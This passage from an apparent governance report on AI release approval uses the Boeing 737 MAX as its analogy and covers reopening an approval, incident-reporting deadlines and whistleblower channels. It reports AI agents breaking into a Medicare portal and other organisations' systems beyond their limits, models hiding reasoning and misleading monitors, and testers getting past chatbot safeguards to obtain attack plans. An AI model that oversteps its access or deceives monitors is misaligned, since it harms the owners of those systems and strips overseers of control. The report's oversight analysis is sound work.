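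Suppose five developers each submit six new or substantially changed models a year, and the agency can review 24 of the 30. The other six, or 20 per cent, go ahead by default. An extension helps if several models arrive at once, but not if the agency is permanently short of staff.

Under the earlier assumptions about a single test, one model in five is unsafe, and the test flags 60 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. If the agency reviewed every model and blocked those it flagged, 10 per cent of the released models would be unsafe. If one model in five skipped the review, that would rise to 12.4 per cent, above the 12 per cent limit that the approver in the example was willing to accept. A customer who knew which models had missed their review could treat those as a 20 per cent risk and the rest as 10 per cent. A law that sets a review deadline should therefore at least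 require the agency to announce when it has not finished.

Removing the deadline would let an understaffed or hostile agency block a model indefinitely by doing nothing. The concern about concentrated power is plausible. According to Tom's Hardware, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after the company refused to relax its restrictions on autonomous weapons. Nothing published shows that this dispute influenced the Fable 5 decision three months later. But without a public standard or a full public explanation, outsiders cannot rule that out, and an agency that acted in good faith cannot prove that it did.

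Under Anthropic's draft bill, only the Commerce Department could ask for a model's suspension and a federal judge would decide, according to a Politico report relayed in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Independent evaluators would examine developers periodically and report any such risk to the department within 72 hours of completing their assessment.

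A judge would have to hear evidence and could be expected to give reasons in public. Public accounts of why the government acted in June rely largely on Anthropic's statements and press reports. The high threshold would make it difficult to use the power for political ends, but also to act on a suspicion, which may be all an agency has when the developer holds most of the evidence. The draft would let developers pay their evaluators, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, and would override some state laws, including some of California's. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House of Representatives.

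## When the product or the evidence changes after the briefing

A board or regulator approves a release based on a file that describes the product at one moment. Developers keep changing and testing the product, so a file that was complete at the briefing may be wrong by launch. An approval is stale once a material fact behind it is no longer true. The Boeing 737 MAX is an unusually well-documented example because several official bodies investigated how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, approved it.

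### How Boeing changed MCAS

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, which made its nose tend to pitch up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that automatically pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. On each flight, MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

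In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speeds, in conditions that airline pilots would hardly ever meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing changed this in March 2016 after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at low speed. The new version also worked at lower speeds and could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees.

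Boeing wanted pilots to be able to switch from the older 737 to the MAX without simulator training, which costs airlines money. In 2013 a group of its employees noted that if they emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". They planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. That description was technically accurate, but it gave the FAA less reason to look closely at MCAS.

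At 8 a.m. on 30 March 2016, the leaders of the MAX programme approved a redesign that made MCAS more powerful. Just over three hours later, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, emailed the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, which decides how much training pilots need. He asked to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual and training material. The official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the House investigators could not determine whether Forkner did.

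The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. Pilots could move to it without simulator training, and their manuals did not explain MCAS. On 29 October 2018, false sensor data activated MCAS more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA issued an emergency directive that did not mention MCAS, and Boeing told airlines about the system three days later. In January 2019 Boeing was still telling the FAA that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the manuals were valid. On 10 March Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later.

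### Why the FAA's information was out of date

Boeing and its critics disagree about how much it told the FAA. Boeing says that it told the agency several times that MCAS now worked at low speeds, and that FAA staff saw it operate on test flights. The Transportation Department's inspector general partly confirmed this. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) reports that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but Boeing submitted no documents detailing it, and key certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training did not know about it.

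Boeing did withhold one important result from the FAA and airlines. In a simulator test in November 2012, one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the outcome "catastrophic". Boeing cited the test repeatedly in internal documents but never reported it, because no specific rule required it to. A typical pilot reacted in about four seconds, so Boeing's engineers may have considered the slow response an exception, but the FAA could have disagreed if it had known about the test.

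A separate cause was that the FAA had delegated much of the review to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans. It had at first kept approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but it delegated one in December 2016. When it rejected a draft of the other in January 2017, it delegated approval of the corrected version. The FAA engineer who recommended delegating one safety assessment told the inspector general that he hadn't known MCAS had been made more powerful, according to The Columbian. An international panel also found signs of "undue pressures" on Boeing employees who held FAA authority (Insurance Journal, *Global Safety Regulators Fault U.S., ‘Undue Pressure’ from Boeing for 737 Max*, 2019).

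Delegation can be reasonable when a regulator is short of specialists. But the FAA used an out-of-date description to decide what it could safely delegate, which also weakened the check that might have caught the error.

The FAA's offices also failed to tell one another what they knew. If its test pilots had passed on what they saw, the Aircraft Evaluation Group might have refused to take MCAS out of the manuals. Better disclosure by Boeing would not have helped if it went to the wrong office. In a 2021 audit, the Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA had still significantly misunderstood MCAS. Five years later, a recommendation that the Aircraft Evaluation Group formally document its approvals was still open.

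### What happened in court

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the Aircraft Evaluation Group, and agreed not to prosecute if the company met certain terms for three years. Boeing admitted concealing information from the group about the changes to MCAS, according to a summary by the law firm Constantine Cannon (2021). It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, including $1.77 billion to airlines, $500 million to relatives of the dead and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million.

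In the agreement, prosecutors blamed two of Boeing's technical pilots. They charged only Forkner, whose lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change. The judge dismissed two of the six charges, and in March 2022 a jury acquitted him of the other four. The FAA official who relied on his email was misinformed whether or not Forkner had committed fraud. An approver who asks an officer to sign an attestation should also ask which engineers the officer consulted, and when.

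The case against the company ended without a conviction. In 2024 the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal. The following year the department asked to drop the charge in return for a further $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending. It argued that a jury might acquit Boeing, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026).

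O'Connor said that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", but that he had no authority to refuse it (Newsmax, *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). An appeals court upheld the dismissal in March 2026 and declined in May to rehear the case (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). Dozens of families had opposed the deal, though Boeing's lawyer told the court that more than 60 others supported it.

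### Duties to keep information current

Congress responded to the crashes in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Section 105 requires manufacturers of large passenger aircraft to give the FAA specified "safety critical information", even if the FAA has delegated the review. The list includes:

- the design and failure modes of any system that changes the flight path without a command from the crew;
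- any failure that the manufacturer expects or has concluded would be hazardous or catastrophic;
- any poor handling that meets the rules only because software corrects it;
- safety assessments of the systems concerned.

Manufacturers must also disclose any newly discovered information or change in design or analysis that would materially alter what they have already submitted. Flight manuals must describe systems of the first kind and explain how the crew should respond if one fails. A manufacturer that knowingly breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

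Under these rules, Boeing would have had to report the ten-second simulator result and send the FAA a correction when it raised the MCAS limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The FAA could not have agreed to leave MCAS out of the manuals. The narrow list is easier to enforce than a general duty of candour, but it is based on the last accident and might omit a new kind of dangerous fact.

The American nuclear rule, 10 CFR 50.9, is much broader. Information that a nuclear plant's operator gives the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must be "complete and accurate in all material respects". An operator that identifies information with a significant implication for public health and safety must also notify the commission within two working days, even if nobody has asked for it.

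This second duty is weak because an operator breaks it only if it has itself identified the information as significant, so a company that avoids drawing that conclusion has nothing to report. Ezell and Bucknall describe this failure of acknowledgment in other industries. An AI approver would do well to borrow from both rules, requiring the original file to be complete and listing the specific events that the developer must report afterwards.

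The EU's Code of Practice already requires a signatory to update its Model Report when the report's reasoning no longer holds. If the signatory deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the report, it must finish the update before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send the AI Office an update at least every six months. But the developer decides whether its own reasoning still holds, much as Boeing decided which changes to MCAS to document.

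### What can change after an AI briefing

Most obviously, a developer may release a later checkpoint that no tester has seen, and further training can add abilities or weaken refusals. New tools can matter as much, even if the model stays the same. A model that the committee reviewed as a chatbot poses a different risk once it can run code, send email or hold a customer's passwords. Boeing made this kind of change to MCAS when it let the existing software act more forcefully and in more situations.

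Weaker safeguards call for another review if the approver relied on them. Stronger safeguards may too, though less often. For example, retraining the model to strengthen its refusals produces a new checkpoint.

The product can also stay exactly the same while the evidence about it gets worse. In the earlier worked example, one honest pass left a 10 per cent risk that the model was unsafe, and the approver was willing to accept up to 12 per cent. Suppose a second, independent test finishes the day after the sign-off and flags the model. The calculation is now

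(0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.06 ÷ 0.15 = 40 per cent

The approval was reasonable when the committee gave it, but nobody should rely on it a day later. UK AISI's second set of results on GPT-6 Astra became public 25 days after the release. Evidence like this should prompt a review of the approval, whether or not it changes the decision.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose the file shows a score of 12 per cent on a dangerous task, and the developer promises to report any update that raises the score by five points. Four updates that each add three points would take it to 24 per cent without the developer having to report any of them. The developer should therefore compare each update with the version the committee approved, not with the previous update.

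### A clause that reopens the approval

A trigger is an event that obliges the developer to go back to the approver. It works best when the developer can't argue about whether it has happened. "Any significant change" is a poor trigger, because the developer judges the significance. A board committee with the power to block a release could attach a clause like this to its sign-off:

> This approval covers only the checkpoint, safeguards, tools and groups of users listed in the file, and management will compare every change with that list and with the test scores in the file. Management will give the committee's chair and technical adviser ten working days' written notice before it replaces the checkpoint, removes or retrains a safeguard, gives the model a new tool or permission, or offers it to a new group of users, and it will not make the change until the committee agrees. Management will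 also notify the chair and adviser within two working days after any employee or contractor learns that a test has crossed its registered threshold, or that any of the company's models, released or not, has gone beyond its authorised limits on a real system. It will give this second kind of notice without waiting for an investigation to finish, and it will not widen access after such an event until the committee agrees. If the committee has not confirmed the approval within ten working days of that notice, the approval lapses, and management will withdraw the model or return it to a version and terms that the committee still approves. Management may make an urgent safety fix at once if it notifies the committee within 24 hours.

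Suppose a tester finds on Monday 3 August that the model has crossed a cyber threshold. The chair must have written notice by Wednesday 5 August, and the approval lapses unless the committee confirms it by Wednesday 19 August. The deadline runs from the tester's discovery, not from the day a senior manager hears of it, so management has a reason to make sure that bad findings are reported quickly.

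The lapse is the most contentious part, since customers could lose a useful product if a few directors fail to meet. But a committee can meet by telephone within two weeks, and letting the approval stand when the committee says nothing would reward a developer for sending a notice that nobody understands. An advisory body can't make a release lapse, but it can state in advance that it will publicly withdraw its non-objection on the same timetable.

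A large developer might trigger paragraph 3 very often. By early October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about security incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A committee could reasonably consider related incidents together and let its adviser recommend which need a full discussion. The committee should still receive the complete list, because a hundred small incidents with the same cause may matter more than one dramatic incident.

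### The Medicare incident and late notice

OpenAI's handling of an incident in Australia shows what happens without a fixed deadline. In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual public safeguards was researching medical spending. It broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI later reported no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information.

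Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses nearly 100 pages of messages, which a minister released to parliament in November, to reconstruct what followed the incident. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of past agent runs. OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, 29 days later, on 10 September.

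Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October and said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before giving a warning. Services Australia ran the portal and could investigate it in ways that OpenAI could not, and the weakness stayed open while OpenAI waited. OpenAI's caution was understandable, because a mistaken warning can cause alarm and waste an agency's time, but Kwon accepted that it is "better to inform, even with partial information", The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

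OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra between recording the incident and notifying Australia. Whenever the SSC actually learned of the incident, under the clause above it would have heard by 14 August, nearly three weeks before the launch. The incident might not have changed the SSC's decision on Astra, but it would have been directly relevant to whether OpenAI could keep its agents within their limits and notice when they exceeded them.

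The notice then moved slowly through the government. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, and the agency's staff first saw the message about 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September, nine days after the email. As at the FAA, some officials knew while others who needed the information did not. A notice clause should therefore name the people who must receive the notice and require them to confirm that they have read it.

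### How the reporting deadlines compare

Few AI laws set a fixed deadline for reporting incidents, and the deadlines differ a good deal. The table includes the aviation and nuclear rules for comparison.

| Rule | What the company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents involving its model | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cyber breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
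| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
| US nuclear rule, 10 CFR 50.9 | Information it has identified as significant for public safety | 2 working days |
| FAA rule, 14 CFR 21.3 | Specified failures and defects in aircraft | 24 hours |

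OpenAI has also set its own disclosure targets. Information Age describes a ministerial staffer's email citing news reports that the company would publicly disclose incidents within six business days if they were ready, and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. OpenAI had not yet announced those targets in August. If it had applied the 12-day target from 12 August, it would have disclosed the Medicare incident by 28 August.

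The types of incident a reporting law covers matter as much as its deadline. California's law mostly covers incidents that cause death or injury, or that reveal or bring about a catastrophic risk, so it may well not have covered the Medicare incident. The EU's five-day deadline for cyber breaches fits the facts better, but it applies to reports to the AI Office and would not have required OpenAI to warn the Australian government. Australia had no equivalent rule. Its government is considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome.

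All of these deadlines start when the company learns of the event or reaches a conclusion about it, so even a 24-hour rule would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI found the Medicare incident. An approver should therefore also ask how quickly the developer reviews its agents' logs and what share it reviews.

### Where the comparison with aircraft breaks down

An aircraft design is fairly stable once the FAA has certified it. The manufacturer builds thousands of near-identical copies, and a change to a safety-critical system is a distinct event, recorded with drawings and a part number. AI developers, by contrast, may train new checkpoints every few days and adjust a hosted model's filters or instructions within hours. If every adjustment needed a vote, the committee would soon approve them all without reading them. The clause above therefore relies on a short list of events and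 measures changes against a fixed baseline.

Aviation also has agreed standards for how severe a failure is and how often it may happen. Regulators expect a catastrophic failure of a large aircraft's systems to be extremely improbable, usually taken to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can use such a standard to judge whether a change uses up the safety margin. No comparable figure exists for a model that might help with a cyber attack, and the testers described earlier often disagree about what a result means. An AI approver therefore has to agree on cruder thresholds with each developer.

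The FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft or ground a fleet, whereas most AI regulators have no power over a model before its release. A board committee that can veto a release is in some ways more like the FAA than a public AI agency is. But the FAA had its powers, its standards and a stable design throughout the MAX programme, and it still approved pilot training for a system that had changed. An AI regulator that gained licensing power would need the same precautions against outdated information.

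Reopening an approval should in one respect be easier for AI than for aircraft. A developer that hosts its own model can often return customers to an earlier version within a day, and can rerun its automated tests on a new checkpoint overnight, whereas American airlines could not fly passengers on the MAX for about 20 months. A short deadline is therefore much less of a burden for such a developer than for an aircraft maker. Once a model has been released for download, the developer cannot recall it, so the approver has to check for late changes before release.

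## Information that reaches the approver by other routes

An approver who receives a test register, a signed attestation and prompt notice of changes still depends on management's honesty, because all three can look complete when management has left out a result. The approver therefore needs at least one source that management does not control. It might reveal the missing result, and management has less reason to hide a result that someone else may report.

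Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, writes that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site, and that the company reportedly knew for months but disclosed the incident only after independent researchers had revealed it. Outsiders had a chance of finding it because it happened on someone else's website. An internal test leaves no trace on outside sites, so often only the developer's own staff know the result.

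### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who then wrote to the SSC. Korbak had worked on why the written reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor, and he was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases. Balesni worked on alignment evaluations and on commitments between companies to keep models' reasoning readable. All three probably had information that an approver of GPT-6 Astra would have wanted.

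Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI told him orally that it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his post. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

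In their letter, Korbak and colleagues explain that Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She asked for the access to be removed, but the IT department did not do it. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. The three also deny leaking the information behind a press article about AI designs that would be harder to monitor. They had heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but nobody at OpenAI had raised it with them.

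OpenAI's research leaders gave the company's fullest public reply in a note on 9 October, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces. They wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied that the researchers' safety concerns had played any part in the firings, and said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising such concerns.

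OpenAI has not published what the further breach was, what information the researchers shared or who received it. According to Nolan, Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while raising a genuine concern, and a company can enforce its rules more strictly against a critic. To judge the case, the SSC would need the investigation file, the policies in force at the time, and information on how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by other staff.

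It isn't clear whether the SSC has looked into any of this. The researchers also sent the letter to the Mission Advisory Council and OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group. They had written to the people who oversee management, but the public answer came from management itself.

The letter contains no test results, but a committee could still use it without deciding who was right about the dismissals. For example, the letter mentions work on the root cause of the drop in monitorability, so the SSC could ask for that analysis by name.

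### What an approver can conclude from silence

The dismissals may affect what other employees are willing to report, whatever the reason for them. An earlier dismissal raised the same worry. Mowshowitz, the commentator who writes as thezvi, recalls that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says the company dismissed him on a pretext after he took security concerns to the board. OpenAI says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, but an employee deciding whether to approach a director will probably consider both claims.

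A calculation with invented figures shows why this matters. Suppose the approver thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that management has left something material out of the file. If it has, a few employees know, and each decides independently whether to tell the approver. Nobody raises a false alarm. With ten such employees and a 20 per cent chance that each one speaks, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 0.107. An approver who hears nothing should then put the risk of an omission at

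(0.1 × 0.107) ÷ (0.1 × 0.107 + 0.9) = 1.2 per cent

| Employees who know | Chance that each one speaks | Chance that the approver hears | Risk of an omission if it hears nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 89% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 20% | 36% | 6.6% |
| 2 | 5% | 10% | 9.1% |

Employees' silence is good evidence that the file is complete only if they are willing to speak, so a director who reassures colleagues that "nobody has complained" may be misreading it. Management can cut off this source of information by frightening employees or by letting fewer of them see a result. Restricting access is sometimes reasonable, for instance with a biological weapons test, but the approver should know how many people have seen each important result. Employees' decisions about whether to speak aren't really independent either, because a widely reported dismissal can discourage all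 of them at once.

### Anonymous accounts in the press

Employees who don't trust internal routes may talk to journalists. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November 2026), Mills reported that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. Mills's sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones had hidden their reasoning or written misleading explanations for their monitors. Some people wanted to keep future models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

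OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed to a delay in training a recent model. In the replies Axios quoted, neither company disputed the description of the tests.

Two dozen sources are unlikely to have invented the same story, though some may have been repeating what they heard from one another. The report identifies no test, failure rate or model, and "many employees" could mean a few dozen or several hundred. Worried people are also more likely than others to talk to a reporter. A petition gives a firmer count of one kind of concern. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to pace AI development. Wang put the total at 1,386 signatures and guessed that this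 was 8 to 10 per cent of all staff at frontier developers. But a signature shows concern about the speed of development, and the signatory may know nothing about any particular model.

A board could use the press report to ask management which unreleased models staff had judged unsafe to release, which tests had shown hidden reasoning, and whether anyone was still using those models internally. The last question matters because, as Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

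Named testimony would be better evidence. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wanted the public to hear directly from these employees. Whether they would agree to testify depends partly on the protection they have.

### Which reports the law protects

Whistleblower laws protect people who report wrongdoing or danger at work, but usually only if they report to certain recipients. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by Nolan, said that California protects employees who report to the government or within their company, but not those who go to the press or a private third party. He knew of no law that would cover disclosures to an outside AI safety organisation, and thought there probably shouldn't be one.

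| Law | Who and what it covers | Report to a board committee | Report to an outside assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents; specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risk, and breaches of the act | Probably protected | Not protected |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | People who learn through their work of breaches of EU laws, including the AI Act | Protected if the committee is part of the company's reporting channel | Generally only if the company has appointed the assessor to run that channel |
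| US Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Staff of listed companies; suspected fraud against shareholders | Probably protected | Not protected |

SB 53 forbids developers from punishing these employees for reporting to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate. A board committee seems to have authority over them, but the SSC is a committee of the board of OpenAI's parent foundation, and a court might have to decide whether that counts. An engineer outside the safety teams who happened to see a bad result might not be covered. Of the two government testers, only CAISI is a federal body, so a Californian employee could be protected when speaking to CAISI but not to UK AISI.

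SB 53 probably doesn't help Korbak if OpenAI dismissed him for talking to METR. It might help if OpenAI dismissed him for warning his managers, provided he reasonably believed the danger he described was serious enough to qualify. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

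The act also requires large developers to let these employees report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee who reported every month, and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. Any officer or director accused in a report is left out. Management can't lawfully close this route to the directors, but a concern raised just after one quarterly report could take almost three months to reach them and arrive well after the launch.

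In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, and the AI Office runs an anonymous reporting tool. Employees may go straight to the authorities. They may go public if their report doesn't lead to appropriate action in time, or if they have good reason to fear an imminent danger to the public. These rules probably do little for a researcher in San Francisco, because member states apply them through their own employment laws.

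US federal law gives much less protection to someone who reports a dangerous model than to someone who reports accounting fraud. A 2025 Senate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect people who report serious dangers from AI even if no law has been broken, but only if they report to the government or within the company.

Bullock reasonably argues against protecting disclosures to any private group, because an employee could then pass trade secrets to any organisation that described itself as concerned with safety. An embedded evaluator is different, since the developer has invited it in. The developer can fix this gap by stating in the evaluator's contract that staff may discuss any safety matter with the evaluator without breaching their duty of confidentiality. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for clear rules on this subject.

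### What Anthropic told investors

Before a company sells shares to the public, it must file a document describing its business and its risks. Anthropic filed one on 26 October 2026. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that 93 of the document's 335 pages covered risk factors. In one of these risk factors, Anthropic warned that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". An approver would find it hard to reconcile that warning with a memo stating only that all evaluations were complete.

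According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, Anthropic also disclosed that it had delayed the pre-training of a new base model for more than a month. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. The company wanted to better protect the model's weights from theft, so the delay isn't evidence that the model had behaved badly.

The filing also described four models that had reached real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. The test environment had stayed connected to the internet by mistake, which Hindustan Times (2026) attributes to an outside testing partner. In one case, an early version of a model working on an impossible task found a stored password, gained administrator access to another organisation's system, changed settings and accessed someone's personal data. Anthropic reported no evidence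 that the models had tried to evade human oversight or had coordinated with one another.

NDTV's description of these incidents as "previously undisclosed" seems mostly wrong. Anthropic announced on 30 July that three of its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported. It disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Anthropic also wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused riskier training environments. The filing doesn't name the organisations involved, so it isn't certain that these are the same incidents, but the number and circumstances fit. The delay to pre-training appears to be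 the main new fact, though some details of the incidents, such as the length of the sessions, may also be new.

Securities law gives a company strong reasons to include such facts. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the registration statement contains a material falsehood or misleads by omitting a material fact. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors can also be personally liable unless they show that they made a reasonable investigation. In a hypothetical case where investors buy $20 billion of shares and lose 10 per cent because of a hidden fact, their claims could reach $2 billion, compared with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation under SB 53.

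A company that warns investors about a risk can also be obliged to disclose that it has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors pursue a case alleging that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had warned of possible data security problems while it knew about an actual one. A developer risks a similar lawsuit if it tells investors that its models "could" escape a test environment when they already have.

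Securities filings are written to disclose what would matter to a reasonable investor, which isn't always what would matter to someone approving a release. A company might leave out a bad result on a biological test if it didn't expect the result to affect revenue. A filing may also be less than frank. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from a close reading that Anthropic had played down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to pay for safety. By his reading, the founders and employees together can also overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so anyone who treats the Trust as an independent check has reason to read those provisions.

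A private company can avoid securities filings altogether. A listed company's first filing is usually its most thorough, and its later quarterly and annual reports may not arrive before a launch. A director can still compare the latest filing with the release file and ask about anything that appears in only one of them, since the company's lawyers and its safety team may have answered the same question differently.

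### Tests without the developer's consent

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits for the US Congress, can use a public chatbot without the developer's permission. GAO's report *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026, describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. The developers did not know about the tests in advance, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*.

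GAO chose the four platforms using survey and web traffic data, then randomly assigned two to a mass-casualty attack scenario and two to an attack on the electricity grid. It tested each platform once. Every platform's safeguards reacted at some point, for example by refusing a request or suspending an account, but investigators got past them and obtained usable information from all four in less than 12 hours each. The investigators checked the resulting plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged them largely viable.

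MeriTalk reports that investigators drew on outside sources and their own experience as well as the chatbots to make the plans, and OpenAI complained that GAO hadn't clearly separated these contributions. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* describes errors in the chatbots' output, including incorrect maps and the wrong date for an event. Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots had given any advantage over an ordinary internet search. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but had not made one, so its tests don't measure how much the models add to what an attacker could already do.

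GAO also accepted that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that nobody should use the results to rank the platforms. If every test had the same chance of success, four successes in four tests would rule out chances below about 47 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. For a single platform, one success in one test rules out only chances below about 5 per cent. But one success is enough to disprove a claim that the safeguards always work, and a board that approved a release because of its safeguards should want to know about it.

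GAO's published report doesn't identify which chatbot produced which results, but the companies appear to know more. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 responses on GPT-6 Astra and reported that the model generally refused more often and gave safer answers, though nobody outside the company has verified this. Directors at all four companies could therefore ask management what GAO told it about their own product, which responses caused most concern, and whether the fix also works against new requests.

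Covert tests avoid some of the problems of invited ones because the developer can't choose the date, the questions or the version, or give the testers an unusually well-protected product. But outsiders can test only what is already on sale, so their results help with the next release or with reopening an earlier approval. The results may also arrive after the developer has replaced the model, as GAO's did. Developers can block covert tests by suspending testers' accounts or enforcing terms of use that forbid attempts to get round safeguards. One company suspended a GAO investigator's account after the testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat histories, and GAO couldn't tell whether this was a safety measure or a fault.

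A board can arrange something similar on its own authority. It could hire a specialist firm to test the public product through ordinary customer accounts, tell only the general counsel, and have the results sent to the committee. The firm would need written permission and strict rules for storing any dangerous answers the product gave. The safety team would then learn how its safeguards and monitoring had performed against testers it didn't know about.

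### A direct channel to the approver

Open letters, leaks and covert tests usually reach an approver after the decision. A committee can get the same kind of information earlier if it gives people a protected way to write to it directly.

The channel should be open to employees, contractors, outside testers and embedded evaluators, whether or not they work on safety. It should accept reports from former employees for at least a year after they leave, since people who have just left may know the most about a pending release. Messages should go to the committee's chair and its technical adviser, without passing through management, human resources or the company's lawyers. A regulator could run its own channel, but should tell employees plainly which laws would protect them.

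Senders should be able to answer questions while remaining anonymous, which a simple two-way messaging system allows. But hiding a name is often not enough. If only three people have seen a test, management can guess who reported it as soon as the committee asks for the transcripts. The adviser can make guessing harder by requesting ten entries from the register at once, including the disputed test.

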